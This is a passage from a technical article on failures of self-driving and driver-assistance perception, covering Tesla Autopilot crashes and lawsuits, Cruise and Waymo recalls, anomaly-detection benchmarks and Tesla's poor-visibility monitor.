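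The Drive's *Alex Roy Tests Tesla's Autopilot 8 Part 1* presented the whitelist as a way to tell an overhead sign, which a car can ignore, from a truck crossing its path. This makes sense in principle, since a truck has no fixed position and would not be on the list. But the list only covers echoes to ignore, and the software must still recognise the remaining ones as reasons to brake.

On 1 March 2019, shortly before sunrise, a truck pulled out of a farm's access road in Delray Beach, Florida, without fully stopping at the stop sign. It was crossing US Highway 441 at about 11 mph when a Tesla Model 3 hit the side of its trailer at 69 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the car lost its roof and coasted for another 1,680 feet. The car's driver, Jeremy Banner, died.

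Banner had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. In the Florida appeal ruling *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Judge Kuntz (2025) recounts that Autopilot stayed on until the impact but did not brake. The ruling mentions no collision warning. The car detected no steering or braking by Banner in the last eight seconds. The sky was not bright enough at that hour to hide a trailer.

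Tesla's engineers later explained the similarity. According to the Press Herald, they testified that the company had not changed Autopilot to account for crossing traffic in the nearly three years between the crashes. One of them, Chris Payne, testified that Autopilot at the time was "not designed to detect that", although Tesla knew that cars might meet cross traffic. Tesla had publicly said that the radar update changed how the system detected obstructions such as the Williston trailer. Both accounts can be true if the update improved obstacle detection in general but left crossing vehicles outside the design. The engineers' testimony is the better evidence on whether the design covered crossing vehicles.

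### Restricting where Autopilot works

Besides improving detection, Tesla could have kept Autopilot off roads with cross traffic. The owner's manual told drivers to use the automatic steering only on "highways and limited-access roads", the latter being roads that vehicles enter and leave by ramps. But the software did not enforce this. It classed US-27A, which has junctions and private driveways, as a "preferred roadway" and allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, said the manual's warning was also ambiguous, because US-27A is arguably a highway.

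In 2017, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify this. The NTSB noted that Tesla's software already used satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road. It also asked for a better way to monitor drivers than a steering-wheel force sensor, which cannot detect whether anyone is looking at the road. The Williston car had gone nearly six minutes without detecting Brown's hands. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe had already adopted a stricter rule, due to take effect in early 2018, which required lane-keeping systems to warn after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and switch off after a minute.

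The NTSB can only recommend changes. NHTSA, which can order a recall, had closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, since the systems had performed as designed. The agencies agreed about what the sensors could do but differed over whether mentioning a detection gap in the manual is enough, or whether the system must be kept from operating where the gap can kill. After the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB listed among the contributing causes both Tesla's failure to limit where the system worked and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking such limits.

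NHTSA later took a harder line. By 2023, the Press Herald reported, it had several investigations open into possible Autopilot defects linked to at least 17 deaths since June 2021. That December, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and checks on drivers' attention. The recall did not confine automatic steering to roads without cross traffic, and in April 2024 NHTSA began to examine whether it had been sufficient. (Its separate investigation of Tesla's software in poor visibility concerns a different weakness.)

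The courts have not resolved the matter either. In February 2025, Kuntz and two other judges ruled that Banner's family could not seek punitive damages from Tesla. They found that Autopilot had complied with industry and regulatory standards, that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers, and that a company is not liable for failing to supply technology that did not exist. This last argument is stronger for detecting crossing trucks than for restricting Autopilot by road type, because that restriction needed only data the car already had. But the family also had to meet a very high legal standard, negligence equivalent to manslaughter. The parties settled in July 2025 on confidential terms, according to Sri's *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*.

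A month later, a federal jury in Miami decided another Autopilot case very differently, assigning Tesla 33% of the blame and awarding $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A Tesla had run a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon. Before the trial, the judge had held that a jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it could not handle (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). The judge upheld the award in February 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when a coalition including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief against the verdict, objecting to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" (U.S. Chamber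 of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

### The bus whose front half disappeared

Automated driving software can detect a vehicle and still mispredict its movement. On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which had two rigid sections joined by a flexible one. Autoblog (2023) reported that the car was travelling at about 10 mph and had moderate damage to its front.

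Cruise explained the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The software had detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car therefore braked too late to avoid hitting the bus.

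Driving software should normally keep track of hidden objects, since a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van is still there. Uber's software performed badly in Tempe partly because it discarded an object's earlier positions. Cruise's software made nearly the opposite mistake. It gave more weight to an outdated prediction about the front section of a bus, which it could no longer detect, than to current measurements of the rear section directly ahead. Because the two sections are joined, the slowing of the rear was good evidence that the front was slowing too, but the software apparently used the connection only to predict the rear's motion from the front's.

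The fault occurred only if the car detected both sections of the bus, the rear section then hid the front one, and the bus then slowed down close to the car, all within a few seconds. Each event is routine in a city with articulated buses, so the corner case was the sequence. If the software had never detected the front section, it might have treated the rear one as an ordinary vehicle and braked in time.

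### The pickup that did not follow its tow truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards along the center turn lane, which is not meant for through traffic. The pickup stuck out diagonally into the travel lane on its right. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving in the same direction as the pickup and only slightly faster, and neither had a passenger.

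Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the rearmost axle of the towed pickup had "a significant steer angle", which kept the pickup at an angle to the tow truck and stopped it from following straight behind.

An ordinary trailer's wheels are fixed in line with its body, so if it swings out of line, the forward pull straightens it. But a pickup towed backwards has its steerable front wheels at its trailing end. If those wheels stay turned to one side, the trailing end rolls out to that side until the wheels point straight down the road, and the body stays diagonal.

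A simple model shows why the angle does not correct itself. Let θ be the angle between the pickup's body and the direction of travel, δ the angle of its wheels relative to its body, *L* the distance from the towing point to that axle, and *v* the speed. If the tow truck drives straight and the tyres do not slip sideways, then

dθ/d*t* = −(*v*/*L*) × sin(θ + δ) / cos δ

The angle stops changing when θ = −δ. If the wheels are straight, δ is zero and the pickup settles in line behind the truck. If they are turned by 25 degrees, it settles at 25 degrees to the road. For a pickup with a wheelbase *L* of 3.7 metres, the trailing axle runs *L* sin δ, or about 1.6 metres, to one side. Waymo did not publish the actual angle, but an offset of this size is easily enough to reach into the next lane.

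Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to this "persistent orientation mismatch", which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo did not disclose what the software had predicted, and the recall form lists the cause as "not reported". The software could plausibly have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it pointed, as most vehicles do, or that it would swing back into line, as most towed vehicles do. Either forecast would have had the pickup moving out of the Waymo car's lane, but it stayed partly inside it.

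The Williston car needed software that could recognise the side of a trailer, whereas the Phoenix cars had already detected the object and needed a better forecast of its motion. More training images of pickups would not have helped much with that, and neither would a better confidence score for the label. A failed prediction could, in principle, have served as a warning. If the software predicts that a vehicle will leave the lane and it is still there a second later, that is a reason to slow down, even if the software has no category for what it is following.

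### Why the second car made the same mistake

Waymo estimated that all 444 vehicles covered by the recall had the fault. The second car was running the affected software and approached the same pickup at a similar angle, in the same sort of lane. Small differences in distance and viewpoint between the two cars' camera and lidar data would not have corrected the software's mistake about how a towed vehicle moves.

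Suppose that a certain unusual vehicle fools a driver once in every 100 encounters. If two drivers meet it and their errors are independent, it fools both about once in 10,000 times. For two cars with the same software in nearly the same position, the second failure is almost certain once the first has happened, so the chance of both is still close to 1 in 100. In symbols,

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong | first wrong)

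and for copies of one program the last term can be close to 1.

For the same reason, agreement between cars in a fleet is no evidence that they are right about a situation like this. If all 444 Waymo cars had driven past the tow truck and made the same forecast, they would have repeated one prediction 444 times. Comparing cars can help expose faults that differ from car to car, such as a dirty camera or a misaligned sensor, but not a fault in the software they share.

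A useful check must be able to fail in different ways from the system it checks. Whatever its limits, Tesla's whitelist used such a check by comparing the software's intended braking with what human drivers did. After the Williston crash, the NTSB proposed another when it repeated its call for all vehicles to broadcast their position and speed by radio. A truck's signal does not depend on whether a camera recognises its side. Engineers also compare separately trained copies of a neural network to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but these copies are less independent than they may appear, because copies trained on the same data can share the same gaps.

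In Phoenix, the first collision was strong evidence that the prediction had been wrong. Waymo reported both collisions to its field safety team, but in its account it does not mention any alert to other cars in the few minutes between them.

### How rare the fault was, and how fast the fix

Waymo told NHTSA that meeting such a combination of vehicles was "exceptionally rare" and that its later analysis had confirmed this, but it gave no figure. The claim is believable because Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024 and had reported this problem with only one tow truck. The affected software dated back to March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for up to 21 months.

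The average number of encounters per mile describes the risk before the first encounter. Once the tow truck was moving slowly through an area full of Waymo cars, another encounter was no longer unlikely, and every car that met it had the same weakness. Rare objects can therefore cause clusters of collisions, which that average does not show.

Shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo began sending a corrected version to its fleet on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and had updated every car by 12 January 2024. It filed a recall, the first of several, in February, after five discussions with NHTSA and a decision by its own safety board. The cars were already fixed by then, so the filing served as a public record of the fault. Waymo did not interrupt its service for the update, so some cars presumably carried passengers with the faulty software for up to a month. That was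 defensible only if Waymo was right that the situation was rare and any collisions would be mild.

Cruise moved faster, updating its 300 vehicles two days after hitting the bus. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, held the cars to a stricter standard than making such crashes rare, writing that the company did not expect them "to run into the back of a city bus under any conditions", as Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023) reported. Cruise traced the fault to an earlier update, released on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision, which had put the same error into every car that received it.

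## Benchmarks of unknown objects: why uncertainty scores miss them

Cruise and Waymo repaired their software only after collisions exposed the faults. Researchers hope anomaly scores can warn of such faults earlier. Since 2019 they have compared these scores on public benchmarks, sets of road images with the unusual objects marked. The first results were poor. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) opens with a street scene containing a tiger, which a leading network of the time labelled "person" with high confidence.

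That network performed semantic segmentation, which assigns a class label to every pixel. Unlike a detector, it could not leave the tiger out of its output. Every part of the tiger therefore had a score, but the score was wrong.

### Ways to put a number on doubt

The simplest measure is the maximum softmax probability. It takes the confidence of the winning class and subtracts it from 1, so the delivery van with scores of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01 has a doubt of about 0.02. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

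*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. For the van it is about 0.13, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Entropy can distinguish cases that score the same on the first measure. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.04.

Monte Carlo dropout is the method of running one network several times with random connections switched off. If pass *t* gives the probabilities *p*ₜ, the epistemic part of the doubt is

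*I* = *H*(average of *p*ₜ) − average of *H*(*p*ₜ)

Suppose every pass gives "vehicle" and "bicycle" a probability of 0.5 each. The average is also 0.5 each, both terms are 0.69, and *I* is zero because the passes all give the same ambiguous result. If half the passes give "vehicle" a probability of 1 and the other half give "bicycle" a probability of 1, the average is the same but each pass has an entropy of zero, so *I* is 0.69. A deep ensemble applies the same formula to separately trained networks instead of passes, and five networks need about five times the computation of one.

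Energy scores go back to the raw scores *f*ₖ, before the softmax function removes their overall level:

*E* = −ln Σ exp(*f*ₖ)

An object with raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 and another with −4, −8 and −9 both get a confidence of 0.98. Their energies are −6.0 and +4.0, and the higher energy indicates that the second object is less familiar. Some methods use only the largest raw score instead of summing over all the scores.

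Density methods look further back, at the features, the long list of numbers *z* that a network computes from an image before it assigns a class. They estimate how common such a list was in training. One way is to measure the distance from *z* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training features. Another fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*, and computes the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation for more in directions where the training features varied little:

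*d*(*z*) = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*))

A third way trains a normalizing flow, a reversible function *g* that reshapes the training features into a standard bell curve with density *q*. The density of a new feature list is then

ln *p*(*z*) = ln *q*(*g*(*z*)) + ln |det(∂*g*/∂*z*)|

where the last term corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *z*. (Engineers also use density scores to choose which recordings to label for training.)

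### Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Blum and colleagues built most of Fishyscapes by pasting objects into Cityscapes, a standard collection of European street images. One part, with 1,000 hidden test images, uses animals, sofas, boats and other things that Cityscapes lacks. A second part takes new objects from the web every three months, so nobody can tune a method to a fixed set. A third part has 275 real test photographs from Lost and Found, an older dataset of small objects lying on the road.

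The main measure is average precision, computed over pixels. Evaluators lower the anomaly score threshold step by step, compute the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous at each step, and average this share over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which can be tiny. The second measure is the false positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

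On the Lost and Found photographs, maximum softmax probability had an average precision of 1.8%, and it flagged 45% of the ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Monte Carlo dropout had a higher average precision, 9.8%, but it required retraining that made the network worse at its main task of labelling ordinary streets.

Density estimation scored far higher on pasted objects than on real ones. The best normalizing flow reached 79% on the web images of March 2019. For the June edition, Blum and colleagues blended the objects in more carefully, and the same method fell to 42%, while maximum softmax probability stayed at about 18%. On real photographs, the flow scored about 4%. The objects there were smaller, which explains some of the gap, but the drop between March and June suggests that the flow had partly detected the pasting.

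*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web, showing 26 kinds of object that Cityscapes lacks, which can appear anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 images of objects on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, some of them at night or in snow. Only the road area is scored in this track, and anything on the road counts as an obstacle, whether or not it belongs to a known class. Chan and colleagues kept the labels private.

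The table gives average precision in percent for the early methods on real photographs.

| Score | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.3 | about 14 | about 0.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.8 | 28.0 | 15.7 |
| Entropy | 2.9 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.8 | 28.9 | 3.7 |
| Deep ensemble | – | 17.7 | 1.1 |
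| Mahalanobis distance | – | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| Density from a flow | 3.0 to 4.7 | 37.5 | 0.8 |

The ensemble, a standard tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty, did barely better than chance on the anomaly track. Large objects dominate pixel counts, so Chan and colleagues also counted whole objects. Even at the most lenient overlap threshold, maximum softmax probability missed 204 of the 262 anomalies and produced 681 false positives.

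One method stood out, scoring about 85% on both tracks. Its developers had trained the network on additional images of out-of-place objects and rewarded it for high entropy on those objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes this as a general pattern, in which detectors trained on labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs tend to do better. The paper says those examples need to be complete and relevant, but nobody can supply a complete set for roads.

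### CODA: objects that detectors leave out

Planners mostly work with boxes around objects, so a benchmark for detectors is closer to what a vehicle uses. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 real scenes from three driving datasets recorded in Germany, Singapore and China. It has 5,937 marked objects in 34 classes, including dogs, pushchairs, wheelchairs and debris. Each object had to be blocking the vehicle's path or about to block it, and had to be either outside the usual classes or an odd example of one.

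The measure was mean average recall, the share of marked objects that a detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well its box must fit. Labels didn't matter, so a detector that called a dog a pedestrian still got credit for finding it. The best detector scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on ordinary scenes from the dataset it had been trained on. Even when a box had to overlap the object by only half, it found 23.2%. A detector called ORE, which uses energy scores to mark objects as "unknown", found 8.3%, compared with 6.8% for the conventional detector it was based on.

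These figures do not estimate how often a car misses strange objects in everyday traffic, because the way the objects were selected made the task harder. For the largest part of the dataset, software proposed candidates by discarding everything an existing detector had found, which left objects that at least one good detector had missed. Over 90% of the marked objects belong to classes outside the usual set, and most are ordinary cones, bollards and barriers. But recall also fell by more than 21 percentage points on average for unusual forms of familiar classes such as cars and cyclists.

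A better uncertainty formula cannot fix these misses, because an object without a bounding box, like the trailer in the Williston crash, has no score to correct.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The best methods have since become much better at the pixel benchmarks. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reached 95.5% on the obstacle track, with a false positive rate of 0.04% at 95% recall. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reached 96.6% on the anomaly track. *LARAD* also lists results for PixOOD, which models the features of known classes without any examples of unknown ones.

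| Method | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | – | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| LARAD | 77.8 | 96.6 | 90.6 |
| PixOOD | 93.6 | 68.9 | 88.9 |

Some methods now need no retraining, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8% on the anomaly track for one of them. According to *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), two older scores, maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance, still perform poorly compared with newer approaches.

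Most of the progress seems to come from better features. SAFe is a density method that uses flows to estimate *p*(*z*) for each known class and adds up the results. Delić and colleagues tested one flow on features from different networks. Average precision was 51.9% with a network trained to classify photographs and 68.7% with a network of the same design and size trained on unlabeled images. A larger change of network raised average precision from 27.6% to 77.5%.

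High scores on these benchmarks need careful interpretation. On an extension of the same obstacle images that requires methods to identify each object separately, SAFe has an average precision of 41.7%, less than half its pixel-level score. On ISSU, a larger benchmark from 2025, it reaches 85.8% for obstacles in video but only 28.7% for anomalies in general when its training images come from a different dataset. SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. A car at 43 mph, the speed of Uber's SUV in Tempe, travels about 148 metres in that time. LARAD avoids the slowest steps by adding a small branch to a single network.

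Comparisons between papers can mislead too. Mu and colleagues report 93.6% for PixOOD on Lost and Found, whereas Delić and colleagues measured 40.6% for what appears to be an earlier version, on a set of images from the same source. Scores also depend on which pixels are evaluated. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) warns that evaluations restricted to the road ignore false alarms on buildings and vegetation. This applies to the obstacle track, where only about 39% of pixels are evaluated, but not to the anomaly track, where almost all are.

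### More certain far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, contrary to intuition, a very common type of network becomes more confident as its input moves away from anything in training. A ReLU network passes signals between its layers through the function max(0, *t*), which has two straight pieces. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.

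Now take almost any input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *α*. After a while the input enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. There the raw scores are

*f*(*αx*) = *α* *Vx* + *a*

for some fixed matrix *V* and vector *a*. As *α* grows, so do the gaps between the scores, and the softmax function depends only on those gaps. The confidence in one class therefore approaches 1.

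Doubling the van's raw scores from 6, 2 and 1 to 12, 4 and 2 raises the top probability from about 0.98 to above 0.999. Temperature scaling with a divisor of 2 would cancel that doubling, but a large enough *α* restores the high confidence for any fixed divisor. Energy would not help in this example either, because it falls from −6 to −12, which marks the input as more familiar.

It is less clear how much this explains confident errors on the road. Pixel values have a maximum, so a camera image cannot be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues say themselves that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A bear in a residential street also changes the image in ways other than scaling its pixel values. The theorem does show that nothing in the design of such a network makes its confidence fall with distance from the training data. Some older designs have this property, such as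 radial basis function networks, where each training example influences only nearby inputs, so the probabilities become nearly equal far from all of them. Hein and colleagues instead trained ordinary networks to give equal probabilities on images of noise, which also lowered the networks' confidence on some unrelated photographs.

### When a new object has familiar features

A more likely problem on roads is that the strange object does not look strange to the network at all. Let *h* be the part of the network that turns an image into features. If a tiger and a crouching person produce the same features, then for any score *s* computed from them,

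*h*(tiger) = *h*(person) implies *s*(*h*(tiger)) = *s*(*h*(person))

This applies to softmax probability, entropy, energy and density, so no threshold on any of these scores can flag the tiger without also flagging the person. In practice, the two objects are hard to separate even when their features are close but not identical.

Training makes such overlap likely, because a classifier only has to keep the information that separates its own classes. If upright shape is enough to tell pedestrians from cars, the network can discard stripes and fur without making more errors in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues on these grounds that the usual scores make errors that cannot be eliminated. They measure whether an input has unusual features or produces an uncertain prediction, not whether it comes from outside the training data. Only a few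 features are useful for recognising a given kind of unknown object, and a network usually cannot learn which ones without examples of that object.

The argument is correct for a fixed network, but the features can be changed. Delić and colleagues kept the scoring method the same and took the features from a network with broader training, and the results improved greatly. This is good evidence for both the diagnosis and a partial cure. A network with broader training is more likely to keep information about fur, but it will still have its own overlaps, which nobody can list in advance.

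Mu and colleagues describe a related weakness. Many detectors learn to detect unusual texture because their training images contain objects pasted in from elsewhere. A traffic cone or a rubbish bin is dangerous in the middle of a lane, but its texture is common in the training data of city networks. Mu and colleagues moved such objects from the background of Cityscapes images onto the road and trained on more than 6,000 of the resulting images. Their method still depends on the original network's confidence, because the added branch gathers evidence only from patches where that network's top probability is below 0.9. It may therefore miss an object mislabelled with a confidence of 0.98.

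A benchmark can mislabel known objects as unknown. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes one whose supposedly unknown objects included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised a detector's score from 0.33 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The original Lost and Found dataset similarly counted children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both.

### Judging by the training distribution

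Schmidt and colleagues propose defining a corner case as an observation with almost no probability under the training data. Under this definition, a detector should estimate that probability directly. They distinguish two types. In a semantic corner case, something new appears in one part of an otherwise normal image, such as a bear on a street. In a covariate corner case, the whole image changes, as in fog or after a sensor fault, but the objects are familiar.

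For the second type, they took a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, averaged its features over the whole image, and measured the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. They evaluated this distance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUROC was 99.8% for Indian roads and 99.9% for a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night, but only 85% for Cityscapes images with artificial fog.

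Schmidt and colleagues also tried averaging the network's own uncertainty over all pixels. For Indian roads, one network's AUROC was 9.5%, far below chance, which means that in roughly nine out of ten comparisons it was less uncertain about an Indian street than about a European one of the kind it had trained on. A car that slowed down when this average rose would have slowed more often on the familiar European streets. The researchers blame poor calibration and the averaging, which hides where in the image the uncertainty lies.

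They argue that the weak result for fog matters less than it seems, because light fog, which is hard to detect, also does little harm to the labelling of ordinary streets. But when they added the lightest fog to the Lost and Found images, one network's false positive rate for unknown objects at 95% recall rose from 26% to 45%, while the fog detector's AUROC was only about 60%. A second network was unaffected.

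Engineers can use the definition to decide what to measure and what to collect. But the definition is based on the probability of an image, and the measurements use features, so they would miss a new object with familiar features even though it counts as a corner case.

### Agreement among copies

An ensemble can avoid this problem if its members disagree about objects unlike their training data. They start from different random weights, so they may draw different class boundaries where there were no training examples. But they share the same images, labels and list of classes, and usually the same design, so they can also make the same mistake. If five members all give the tiger the same class probabilities, with 0.98 for "person", the entropy of their average equals the average of their entropies, and the epistemic score *I* is zero.

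The SegmentMeIfYouCan results are consistent with ensemble members sharing errors, but they do not separate this from other causes. At the most lenient setting, the ensemble missed 335 of 388 obstacles and produced 3,758 false detections. Its members therefore often disagreed about ordinary patches of road. These totals do not show how many misses came from shared errors and how many from a threshold set high to limit false alarms. Training members on different data or with different sensors should help more than adding a sixth member trained the same way.

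### What a false alarm rate of 1% means

Even a monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of frames can produce far more false flags than correct ones when dangerous objects are rare. At 10 frames a second, it checks 36,000 frames an hour and raises 360 false flags, or one every ten seconds. Suppose that a dangerous unknown object appears once in 100 hours, stays in view for five seconds, and triggers a flag in 95% of its 50 frames. Over those 100 hours, the monitor produces about 48 correct flags and 36,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 760 is correct.

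To raise only one false flag in 100 hours, the monitor could be wrong in at most one frame in 3.6 million. Requiring several flags in a row helps less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent, because the shadow or patch of tar that causes a false flag in one frame is still there in the next. With independent errors, three false flags in a row would occur with a probability of 0.01³, or about once in 28 hours. If false flags instead come in runs of ten, the 360 flags an hour form 36 separate alarms, and a three-frame rule removes none of them. The rule also delays the response to a real object by two frames, or a fifth of a second, which is a shorter version of Uber's one-second wait.

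Rates per pixel are even harder to interpret. On a two-megapixel image in which the road fills 39%, SAFe's false positive rate of 0.04% amounts to about 300 pixels. These would do no harm if they were spread along the edge of a real obstacle, but in one clump they would form a phantom object, since Chan and colleagues discard only regions smaller than 50 pixels. Normal points also far outnumber anomalies in lidar data. *ReinSeg* (2026), which combines lidar with eight cameras, uses a test set in which 87,499 of the 193.9 million laser points belong to anomalies. That is about 45 of the 99,000 points in each scan, and a false positive rate of 1% would add nearly 1,000 false anomaly points per scan.

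How many flags are tolerable depends on how the vehicle responds to them. Emergency braking every ten seconds would be unacceptable, but a car could slow slightly or give more weight to another sensor. A monitor with a narrower task, such as Tesla's detector for poor camera visibility, handles fewer kinds of input, but the same arithmetic applies.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can avoid a tree stump without identifying it. Class-free obstacle detection looks for anything solid in the vehicle's path or, equivalently, for free space in which to drive. This is the best response to the poor results above because it does not depend on a network assigning high uncertainty to unknown objects.

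In outline, the software that proposed candidates for CODA first removes lidar points from the ground. It then compares neighbouring laser beams and measures the angle between the longer beam and the line that joins the two points they hit. A wide angle suggests one continuous surface, while a narrow angle means one point lies well behind the other and probably belongs to another object. Points on the same surface form a cluster, and each cluster becomes a box in the camera image. One filter then removes background, such as buildings, and another removes objects that a normal detector already recognises.

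Li and colleagues tested it on the part of CODA that they had selected without using it. With a required overlap of 50%, it found 44.9% of the large corner cases, compared with 8.3% for a standard detector. With a required overlap of 30%, it found 63.9%, compared with 28.8%. A similar camera-based method on the obstacle track paints over a patch of road to match its surroundings and compares the result with the photograph. It missed 79 of 388 obstacles, the fewest of any method tested in 2021, but it also produced 580 false detections.

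Class-free methods can also miss objects. Removing the ground usefully discards tin cans and small branches, but it could also discard a low, flat piece of metal. Distant objects are harder to detect because they return few laser points. These methods can easily end up relying on class labels, for example to filter out background. *SDAC*, a 2024 simulated dataset by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, shows an overturned white bus that a segmentation network without a "bus" class labelled as buildings. A background filter that relied on this network would delete the bus even though the lidar had correctly found it as a cluster. SAFe could fail in a similar way because it sets the anomaly score to the minimum wherever a second model identifies road, vegetation or sky.

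A more thorough approach keeps unknown objects in the list. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) adds an "unknown" class to the known ones and requires the software to group the unknown points into separate objects. The planner can then receive a position and size for each object, and tracking can add a speed.

It still has to use them sensibly. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar class, "other", but treated every object in it as static.

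## Tesla's detector for poor visibility, 2021–2026

Since 2021, Tesla's cars have carried a monitor that is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has made the camera images too poor to drive by, and then warn the driver. This is a narrower task than finding unknown objects, and the conditions are part of everyday driving. Even so, NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the monitor may have failed.

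### The move to cameras alone

Tesla made radar a primary sensor in 2016, but in May 2021 it began to drop the front-facing radar and rely on cameras alone. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), some Tesla engineers had tried to talk the chief executive, Elon Musk, out of the change. They reportedly warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

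According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), when Tesla made the switch, it developed a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The detector works alongside the Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system.

Tesla has not published how the detector works, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) names two components, a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks for the training images and threshold of each, so both are probably trained classifiers that trigger a response when a score crosses the threshold. NHTSA is interested only in conditions that the car cannot clear by itself. The car can deal with ordinary rain by using its wipers, darkness by using its headlights, and some bright lights by changing the camera exposure.

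### How early a warning must come

A warning is useful only if the driver has time to look up, understand it and brake. If the driver starts braking *t* seconds after the alert, at speed *v* and with deceleration *a*, the car needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

to stop. At 70 mph (31.3 m/s), with a two-second reaction and firm braking at 7 m/s², that is about 133 metres, or 4.2 seconds of travel at the original speed. Now suppose that fog hides everything more than 60 metres away. An alert that waits for an obstacle to appear leaves 1.9 seconds, so the car would hit a stationary obstacle before the driver touched the brake.

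The detector therefore has to react to the fog itself, before anything appears in it. The car could also slow down on its own. On the same assumptions, a driver could stop within 60 metres from about 41 mph. NHTSA asked Tesla how much time passes between the fog or glare coming into view and the alert, and between the alert and the handover. It also asked whether the car brakes or slows before it hands over.

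Tesla can fairly expect drivers to notice fog and take care in it, but drivers cannot see how badly fog or sun has affected the camera image, and a sun visor that shades their eyes does not shade the camera. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA also raised the possibility that drivers did not realise they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions.

Tesla's publicity made that misunderstanding more likely. NHTSA asked the company to justify statements including a post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post whose video said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

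In 2024, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why. Frequent loud warnings can annoy drivers until they stop paying attention, which could justify a gentler alert. But the drivers who most need the warning are those looking elsewhere, and a silent yellow message does little for them.

### Nine crashes

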